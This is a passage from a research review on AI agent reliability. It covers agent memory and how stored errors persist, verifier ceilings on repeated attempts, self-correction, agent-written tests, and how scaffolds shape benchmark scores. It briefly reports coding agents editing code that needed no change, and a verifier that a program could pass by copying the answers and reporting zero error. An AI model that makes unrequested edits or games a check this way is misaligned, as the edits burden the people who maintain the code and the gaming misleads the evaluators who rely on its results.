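| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Memory usually helped, but in seven of the nine rows, an agent with both trajectories and lessons did worse than one with trajectories alone. On ScienceWorld, Llama 4 Scout with both scored lower than it did without memory, though only by about one task in 60. ExpeL, which the researchers also tested, cut the same model's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.3 to 7.2 percent.

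Gemma was the exception. Adding lessons to trajectories helped it on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld, keeping both gave the best result, but the 2.2-point lead over Anti-Persistence is well within the variation between repetitions. Without memory, Gemma was the strongest of the three models, so it may be better at ignoring bad lessons, but the experiment did not test this.

A second experiment changed only whether the system kept the advice it had written. The system did better in all four comparisons when it discarded the advice. Llama 4 Scout's success rate on ALFWorld was 54.7 percent when the system discarded the advice and 26.7 percent when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, the difference was only 3.3 points.

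The advantage over storing plain trajectories is less certain. Wang and colleagues tried eight other settings for how many records the system retrieves and how quickly old results lose weight. On WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored between 44.7 and 50.0 percent with these settings, below the 50.7 percent it reached with plain trajectories. On ALFWorld, Anti-Persistence outperformed plain trajectories with all eight.

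None of these results directly shows old errors producing new ones. To look for this, Wang and colleagues flagged lessons whose use was associated with lower success, then traced which lessons came from runs that had used a flagged one. In most of the six settings they examined, these descendants were more likely to be flagged too. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation can't establish cause. An agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would make both a lesson and its descendants look harmful.

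The two studies of lessons seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found that lessons alone raised the average score by 7.5 points, but Wang and colleagues found them worse than plain trajectories. One likely reason is that WikiTrace's lessons came from runs made without memory, so *q* was zero and no lesson could influence the evidence for another, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents learned from runs that their own lessons had shaped. The studies also used different models and different methods of writing lessons.

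### Errors that disappear from the answers

An agent can stop repeating an error in conversation while the error remains in its memory. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors to see how long they lasted. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each, on topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's reply with either a correct statement or a matching false one, then tracked the effects over the remaining 12 turns.

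A false reply can affect later turns in two ways. The system may write it into memory, or the user may ask a follow-up question that assumes it is true. To separate these effects, the researchers ran four versions of each conversation, with a language model playing the user. The error appeared in memory, in the material used to write the next question, in both, or in neither.

The tests used two small models, each with 7 billion weights, and a memory that the model rewrites after every turn. One turn after the error entered both ways, the error raised the share of replies containing the false statement by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. After 12 turns, these increases had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

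The errors stayed in memory after they had faded from ordinary replies, and direct questions about the false fact still brought them out. The models also still gave the false answer a higher probability than they otherwise would have. A developer who checks only the conversation could therefore conclude too early that an error is gone.

The study includes only conversations in which the system wrote the error into memory, about 120 for each model. The results therefore show how long an error lasts once it is stored, but not how often the system stores one.

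Errors gradually disappeared when the model kept rewriting its memory, but they stayed at a high level throughout when the memory stored each exchange separately. Rewriting removes both correct and incorrect information, so it helps when it removes a planted error and hurts when it removes a correct puzzle solution.

The researchers also tried repairing the damage three turns after planting the error. Restoring only the conversation history cut the remaining effect by 27.5 percent. Restoring the memory cut it by 70.2 percent, and restoring both cut it by 98.3 percent. These repairs used a clean copy of the same conversation, which a real system would not have.

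### Tests of memory over long conversations

Most tests of long-term memory consist of questions about a long history. LongMemEval, one of the most widely used, has 500 questions, each with past conversations totalling about 115,000 tokens. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists six types of question, which cover facts the user stated, things the assistant said, preferences, information spread over several conversations, the timing of events, and facts that have changed. Some questions have no answer in the history, and the correct response is to state that. Another test, LoCoMo, has 1,540 questions about very long dialogues.

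Questions about changed facts are especially relevant to agents. If a user gave one address in March and another in June, the system should use the June address. A similarity search may return either, because an outdated fact resembles the question as closely as the current one. The conversations in LongMemEval cover about 33 months, according to *Selective Forgetting* (2026), which is long enough for facts to change.

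*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that these tests score answers, but an agent can give the right address when asked and still send a parcel to the old one. It introduces MERIT, a test that checks the state of a simulated world after the agent has acted. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeds only if it acts on the latest value. Among other recent tests, BEAM extends the history to 10 million tokens, and HaluMem looks for false statements at each stage of extracting, updating and using a memory.

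### How the remedies compare

Linking lessons to their sources lets the agent catch an error before acting on it, but leaves the error in memory. In Lee and colleagues' failure analysis, wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 13 failures with WikiTrace and 26 with lessons alone. The links also made lessons from failed runs safer to use. These lessons raised scores more than lessons from successful runs, but without the links they also caused the most regressions. The links added about 17 percent to the cost of each task. The main limit is the size of the memory, because WikiTrace puts every lesson in the context window. A larger memory would need a way to select lessons, which could leave out one the agent needs.

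An agent that discards lessons after use cannot later retrieve an old error in the form of a rule. It can still pick up the error from a trajectory, as Xiong and colleagues' results show, and it loses good lessons along with bad ones. It also has to store a growing number of trajectories. Zhang and colleagues favour keeping raw records for now, but expect that agents will eventually need some form of lesson to cope with the volume.

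Pruning deletes lessons or trajectories that seem unhelpful, but it usually relies on the same success-or-failure labels that made the lessons unreliable. AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes its lowest-scoring lessons, did worse than an unpruned store of lessons in six of Wang and colleagues' nine settings, better in two and the same in one. AutoRefine also writes and retrieves lessons differently, so pruning may not be the cause. Xiong and colleagues had more success deleting trajectories that agents rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. Combined with a filter on what enters memory, these deletions raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything.

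One way to try to keep errors out of memory is to test work before storing it. *PREPING* (2026) describes a system that invents practice tasks before an agent goes into use, has the agent attempt them, and stores only the runs that pass a check. The system keeps a separate record of rejected tasks to decide what to practise next, but doesn't show that record to the working agent.

The benefit of such a check depends on how well it predicts what will help later. In one of Wang and colleagues' WebShop tests, GPT-5.5 reviewed each lesson before it was stored, and the success rate of an agent with lesson memory rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

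## How far can a checking tool raise reliability?

A verifier can review lessons before the agent stores them, but it more commonly checks an answer or action before the agent submits it. A good verifier makes the agent more reliable by catching mistakes and letting the agent try again. How much it helps depends on how often it accepts wrong answers and how often the agent produces right ones.

### What each kind of check can establish

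| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before | The formal statement may not express the intended problem |
| Rule check | The proposal obeys the rules a developer wrote | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
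| Model judge | A second model finds the answer acceptable | Any error the second model misses |
| Self-review | The same model still finds its answer acceptable | Any error the model misses twice |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call a proof checker an oracle because it never accepts an incorrect proof. Unit tests and model judges are imperfect verifiers because both let some wrong answers through. A rule check can apply its rules perfectly and still miss an error. For example, the refund checker would have missed that the $19.20 left out the tax.

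Unit tests miss errors in a similar way. One problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed a fuller set that included decimals.

Passing tests is also weak evidence that code is well written. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reorganise existing code without changing what it does. Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed 60 to 80 percent of the tasks. Pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower on a checklist written by engineers, often because the agent had left obsolete code behind or done only half of the reorganisation.

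### Can a model correct itself?

Self-review is the easiest check to set up because it needs only another call to the same model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. According to *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), performance fell on every benchmark they used.

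In CRITIC, a method that Gou and colleagues published the same year, the model checked its answers with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, then revised them using the results. This improved its answers. The two results are compatible because a search result or a program's output can contradict the model, while a model that rechecks its answer without tools relies on the same judgement that produced the mistake.

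Later work has found both losses and gains from self-review. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Answering again without a review would, on average, have made as many answers better as worse, so the reviews did worse than a rerun.

In 56 percent of cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it unchanged. Successful reviews mostly caught errors in formulas, calculations or concepts. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percent on easy questions and by 1.1 percent on hard ones, probably because the models had more correct answers to change to wrong ones on the easy set.

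*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports more favourable results for self-review. It improved on a single answer across tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning and word games, most consistently where answers were easy to verify. Stronger models sometimes gained little, and weaker ones sometimes could not make the revision. The study did not compare self-review with other uses of extra computation, such as making several attempts and choosing among them, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

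### The limit on choosing among several attempts

An agent with a separate verifier can make several attempts and submit one that the verifier accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often this succeeds.

For a given task, let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability

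*a* = τ*p*

It is wrong and accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*), so the verifier accepts an attempt of either kind with probability

*s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The agent makes *N* independent attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. The chance of *N* rejections is (1 − *s*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. An accepted answer is correct with probability *a* ÷ *s*, however many others the verifier has accepted. Multiplying the two gives the chance of submitting a correct answer:

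*S*(*N*) = (*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a ceiling of *a* ÷ *s*. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. On a task where the chance of a correct answer is *p* = 0.3, the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted (*a*) is 0.27, and the chance that any answer is accepted (*s*) is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. The ceiling on reliability is *a*/*s*, or 79 percent. On a harder task with *p* = 0.05, *a* is 0.045, *s* is 0.14 and the ceiling is 32 percent. The table shows how often each outcome occurs, in percent.

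| Attempts | *p* = 0.3: correct | *p* = 0.3: wrong | *p* = 0.3: nothing submitted | *p* = 0.05: correct | *p* = 0.05: wrong | *p* = 0.05: nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 7 | 66 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 86 |
| 5 | 69 | 18 | 13 | 17 | 36 | 47 |
| 10 | 78 | 20 | 2 | 25 | 53 | 22 |
| No limit | 79 | 21 | 0 | 32 | 68 | 0 |

When the agent has only one attempt, the verifier lowers the success rate on the easier task from 30 to 27 percent because it rejects some correct answers. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. A language model that screened one proposed fix per bug reduced the share of bugs solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

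The check may still be worthwhile because, in the example, it cuts wrong submissions from 70 percent to 7 percent. For a refund agent that can pass rejected cases to staff, this reduction may matter more than the lost successes.

The success rate can never exceed pass@*N*, because at least one of the attempts has to be correct. A verifier that only accepts or rejects therefore makes the agent more reliable on tasks it already solves some of the time, but can't help it solve new ones. A verifier that explains its rejections could do more, since the explanation may contain something the model didn't know. The formula doesn't cover this case, because later attempts would depend on earlier ones.

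In practice, the gap between finding a correct answer and selecting it can be very large. Iyengar used recorded attempts by Llama-3-8B at competition problems from the MATH dataset. As the number of attempts grew, the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached 98 percent, but choosing the most common answer to each problem succeeded only about 43 percent of the time.

### Why hard tasks stay unreliable

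The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted answers, the odds of a correct one are

*a* ÷ (*s* − *a*) = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (τ ÷ *f*)

The verifier multiplies the original odds by τ ÷ *f*, which is 9 in the example. When *p* is 0.3, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which gives a ceiling of 79 percent. When *p* is 0.05, they rise from 1:19 to 9:19, or 32 percent. When *p* is 0.01, the ceiling is 8 percent. Raising the ceiling to 79 percent at *p* = 0.05 would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

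If the agent never gets a task right, every answer the checking tool accepts is wrong. One attempt then has a 10 percent chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, and ten attempts have a 65 percent chance. Extra attempts therefore make the agent more likely to submit a wrong answer that looks correct, rather than submit nothing.

An average success rate can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts when some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B solved the MATH problems 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A developer therefore has to apply the formula to each task and average the results, rather than apply it once to the average *p*.

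The earlier study by Stroebl and colleagues showed how imperfect tests affect weaker models. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per problem in MBPP, another set of simple programming exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier, then checked which of the passing programs were correct with much fuller test sets.

Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts with these tests would let them match that accuracy.

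Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for wrong programs that pass. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, all four models they examined did best with five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, so later attempts mainly go to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With that penalty, an accepted answer needs at least an 80 percent chance of being correct to be worth submitting. The verifier in the example just misses this threshold on the easier task, where its ceiling is 79 percent, and falls far short on the harder one.

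Iyengar's results seem to contradict this. On HumanEval, the false acceptance rate rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Both studies count the wrong programs that pass, but Iyengar divides by all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divide by all passing programs.

A stronger model's wrong programs can pass a verifier more often than a weaker model's, even when a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 3 percent of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12 percent of the weak model's. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore measure again what share of wrong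 programs the verifier accepts, because the old rate may no longer apply.

### Judges that share their mistakes

One way to improve a verifier is to replace it with a majority vote of several. If three verifiers each accept 10 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones, and their errors are independent, the majority accepts 2.8 percent of wrong answers and 97.2 percent of right ones. On the task with *p* = 0.05, this raises the ceiling from 32 to 65 percent. But if all three make exactly the same mistakes, the ceiling stays at 32 percent.

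Voting can even make checking less reliable. If a particular wrong answer fools each judge with a probability of 0.75, a majority of three accepts it 84 percent of the time. Voting strengthens whatever most judges tend to believe, so it can make them more likely to accept convincing wrong answers as well as correct ones. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower the ceiling on reliability exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

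He tested this on recorded verdicts from eight language models, which had judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single judge picked at random accepted 50.7 percent of wrong answers and 93.1 percent of right ones. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted 53.4 percent of wrong answers and 95.5 percent of right ones, so the ratio τ ÷ *f* fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79.

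These totals mix easy and hard problems, so Iyengar also calculated the ceiling for each problem. Going from one call to nine lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of the problems but barely changed the average or the share of problems solved.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting helped. With nine calls instead of one, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 percent more right ones. The average ceiling rose from 57 to 64 percent. With 64 attempts per question, the success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. A developer can't tell which of the two results to expect without measuring how the judges behave on the relevant kind of task.

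Another selector, which submits the answer with the highest combined score from a set of weaker verifiers, reversed the pattern. It succeeded on 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA it succeeded on about 43 percent, less than a single judge call did.

Models that generate answers also share weaknesses. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same MATH problems. Dividing the attempts between them raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

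### Tests that agents write for themselves

Coding agents often write their own tests while fixing a bug. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In the first 3,000, six models worked in a simple scaffold that advised them to test their fixes but let them choose how. The table gives percentages of the 500 tasks.

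| Model | Wrote a new test file | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote test files but performed nearly as well as the best models. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how writing tests affects any one model. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four of the models and ran the same tasks again.

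| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change (points) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

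None of the four changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant. The models mostly followed the new instructions. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.2 wrote new test files rose from 2 to 96 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's share rose from 62 to 98 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking still wrote them on 30 percent of tasks after being told not to, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner on 15 percent.

The results do not rule out a modest benefit from testing. Both models told not to write tests solved fewer tasks. Together they gained 91 tasks and lost 113, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. Without a rerun under the original instructions, nobody can tell how many of these changes came from the new tests. The two sets of runs also differed slightly in software version and connection,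 which may have affected the results.

The study compared writing more new test files with writing fewer. Under either instruction, an agent could still run the project's existing tests or try out code without saving it as a test file, so the study also does not show that independent tests are useless.

Many of the new files did little checking. For all five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, commands that print a value outnumbered commands that test whether a value is correct. Printing helps an agent see what the code is doing, but the agent still has to notice when a value is wrong.

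A test that the agent writes also tends to reflect the agent's misunderstandings. If the agent misreads the bug report, it may write the wrong fix and a test that checks for the wrong behaviour, and the test will pass. A test that someone else writes from their own reading of the report can fail and reveal the mistake, because their errors are less likely to match the agent's.

Raghavendra and colleagues measured how well agents' tests detect faults. They ran each agent's tests twice, first on working code and then with the relevant code replaced by a stub that does nothing. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second.

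In one task, the stub replaced an email-processing function and always returned zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test using messages that the program had already processed, for which zero is the correct result, so the test passed with both the real function and the stub. The reference tests used cases in which the function has to mark, move or delete messages, which the stub can't do. No model passed more than 45 percent of the test-writing tasks, though a pass also required the tests to cover everything on an engineers' checklist.

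SWE-bench Verified is poorly suited to detecting small effects. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's makers collected accepted code changes from public projects, kept those with a test that failed before the change and passed after it, and had software engineers remove tasks with unclear reports or overly strict tests.

The screening missed many problems. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had led the screening, published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

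Both flaws could hide the value of an agent's tests. A model that remembers the published fix has little need to test it, and a correct fix still counts as a failure if the benchmark's own tests reject it. Published solutions and weak tests were already known problems in the original SWE-bench in 2024. According to Iyengar, 26 of the 500 tasks in the Verified set have not been solved by any of 175 submitted systems. Some of these may be very hard, and others may have faulty tests.

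### When an agent doesn't act on a check

A check is useful only if the agent runs it and responds correctly to the result. Gloaguen and colleagues applied the correct fixes for 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug reports. The agents only had to notice that each bug was gone and leave the code alone. Changes to tests, comments and documentation did not count against them. Five recent models still made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

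The researchers read through the runs and found that agents often changed the code without first trying to reproduce the bug. Other agents confirmed that the bug was gone and changed the code anyway. More reasoning made no significant difference. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
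|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

Asking for a check helped only when the instructions also included what to do if the check found nothing wrong. This added instruction did not reduce the models' success on ordinary, unfixed bugs.

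The last instruction caused trouble when a bug was only partly fixed. Researchers applied an incorrect fix, written by a weaker model, in each of 150 tasks. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 71 percent of them and GPT-5.4 mini in 77 percent. With the last instruction, the figures rose to 81 and 94 percent. The agents' own attempts to reproduce the bug evidently missed many remaining faults, much as a weak test accepts a wrong program. The project history also showed a recent change aimed at the bug, which may have given the agents false confidence.

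An ordinary coding benchmark would miss the unnecessary changes because it runs a fixed set of tests on the final code, and an edit that breaks none of them counts as a success. A company that lets agents handle its bug reports would still have to review and maintain the extra code.

### When the verifier is faulty

Researchers usually treat the verifier's verdict as the truth when they score an agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers of its own benchmark, which asks agents to repair old software or build engineering programs from a specification. Of these defects, 24 made the verifiers reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

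Many of the false rejections came from mistakes in the expected answers or the pass marks. For example, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, but the reference answer differed because it applied a scale factor that was not in the specification. In other tasks, the specified method could not achieve the accuracy that the verifier required.

In one of the two false acceptances, the verifier gave full marks to any program that passed at least 90 percent of its cases. The cases were 13 circuit designs, so a program could get full marks even when the verifier had proved one of them wrong.

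The other occurred in a task on simulating fluid flow. The specification included the exact solutions to the test cases, and the verifier relied on the program's own report of its error. Liu and colleagues showed that a 134-line program could pass by copying the solutions and reporting an error of zero, without simulating anything. The three best models had written real simulations, but the verifier could not distinguish them from a program that copied the answers. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the passing scores proved the models could do this kind of work.

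The researchers may have found a larger share of the false rejections than of the false acceptances, because people tend to investigate when a strong model fails but seldom when a wrong answer passes. The ratio of 24 to two therefore doesn't mean that verifiers reject correct work 12 times as often as they accept incorrect work.

More attempts can make up for false rejections, but they don't lower the false acceptance rate. With a verifier that accepts only a tenth of correct answers and no wrong ones, reliability has a ceiling of 100 percent, and at *p* = 0.3 it reaches 95 percent after 100 attempts. More attempts don't help, however, if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a task, as one with an unreachable pass mark does.

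Liu and colleagues recommend three checks on a verifier:

- Solve each task by the prescribed method to confirm that a pass is possible.
- Investigate when several separately written solutions agree with one another but not with the reference.
- Recalculate any figure that the program reports about its own work.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong, but the models may also share an error. In one case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the correct reference value. The program that created the task had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring its area, but the grading program had not.

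A developer can also measure a verifier's error rates before relying on it. Iyengar's method makes typically 8 to 64 attempts at each of a small set of tasks with known answers and estimates *p*, τ and *f* from the results. It then chooses how many attempts to make and how many times to check each one. On new tasks, some version of the method always came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model or the maximum number of checks, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The estimates are useful only if the trial tasks resemble the agent's real work and their recorded answers are correct.

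## How much of an agent's measured performance comes from its scaffold?

A model uses calculators, search, memory and verifiers through its scaffold, the software around the model, so a test of any of these tools also tests the scaffold. Changing the scaffold can nearly double a model's score, make no measurable difference, or lower it.

### How to test a scaffold

A good test keeps the model fixed, changes one part of the scaffold, gives both versions the same budget and number of attempts, and runs each version several times. It then repeats the comparison with other models and settings, because a part may help only in some combinations.

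*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. It cites two results on a set of website tasks to illustrate how much scaffolds matter. GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in one called BrowserUse cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, so they don't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the scaffold.

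Researchers need to change part of a scaffold to measure that part's effect, because comparing runs within the same scaffold can mislead. On three of the benchmarks, agents that checked their work were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed. But the agents decided when to check, and they may have done so mostly when they already had a promising answer, so checking may not explain all of the difference.

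Unequal budgets can make a scaffold look better than it is. Suppose an agent solves a task 40 percent of the time, and a new scaffold makes three attempts and submits one that passes a perfect test. Its success rate is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, but the old scaffold would do equally well with three attempts and the same test. A note by METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is good enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending when extra spending raises the score a lot.

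Repeated runs matter because many agent benchmarks are small. CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, has 45 tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each task, two runs with the same setup would often differ by four or five tasks, or about ten percentage points.

To test for an interaction, an evaluator needs all four combinations of two changes, such as a new model and a new scaffold. Let *S*₀₀ be the score with neither change, *S*₁₀ the score with only the new model, *S*₀₁ the score with only the new scaffold, and *S*₁₁ the score with both. Then

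interaction = *S*₁₁ − *S*₁₀ − *S*₀₁ + *S*₀₀

If the result is zero, the two effects add, but if it is large, nobody can say what share of the improvement comes from the scaffold. The same formula works for two parts of one scaffold, such as a memory store and a verifier.

Software faults can also decide the outcome of a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues discarded one scaffold for τ-bench because its worked examples included tasks from the test. In another benchmark, the task instructions called for a blank answer if the agent found nothing, but the scaffold required an answer and a separate flag. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

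### The same model in different scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues compared benchmark-specific scaffolds with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffolds did better in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so some of the difference may be due to spending. On the website tasks, Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with SeeAct.

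*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, shows how large such an interaction can be on CORE-Bench Hard. It compares the team's specialised scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
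| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |

Starting from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, switching only the model to Opus 4.5 lowers the score by 9 points, and so does switching only the scaffold to Claude Code. Making both changes raises it by 27 points. The interaction between model and scaffold is therefore about 44 points, larger than the 27-point improvement itself. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4.1.

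The Opus 4.5 runs cost $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, so higher spending doesn't explain the result. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

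The team later raised the score from 78 to 95 percent by correcting the grading of several tasks and removing one that had become impossible. Those were changes to the evaluation, so the scaffold's effect is the increase from 42 to 78 percent.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial agents with METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and finds no advantage for Claude Code. ReAct is the basic agent loop. In Triframe, one model call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals before the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

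METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, which is almost even. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe in 14.5 percent, which slightly favours Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

METR gave both scaffolds the same number of tokens for each model. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. METR also reviewed the tasks on which the commercial agents did unusually badly and corrected runs that had failed only because of an extra space or line break.

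METR's estimates of time horizons are imprecise, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate difference. Preliminary tests had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR probably compared each commercial agent with the better of its own two scaffolds for that model. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for people who check in on the work, but these tests had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more.

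The two findings about Opus 4.5 are compatible because each compares Claude Code with a different scaffold. CORE-Agent may have limited the model in a way that ReAct did not. The tasks also differed, and neither comparison shows which part of Claude Code was responsible for any difference in performance.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

If the best scaffold depends on the model, a leaderboard may rank combinations of model and scaffold well but say little about the models themselves. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this using an expanded set of almost 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated how much of the variation in results comes from each source. For a benchmark with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of its model ranking is

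*M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*t* + *C*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*))

*M* is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *T* is the variation because some models suit particular tasks, *C* is the variation because some suit particular scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variation. "Reliability" here means that the ranking would hold up in a new test, not that an agent behaves consistently.

Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*t* and *E*/(*ts*) but leaves *C*/*s* unchanged. For example, if *C* is as large as *M*, a test with one scaffold cannot exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. The limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.8 with four.

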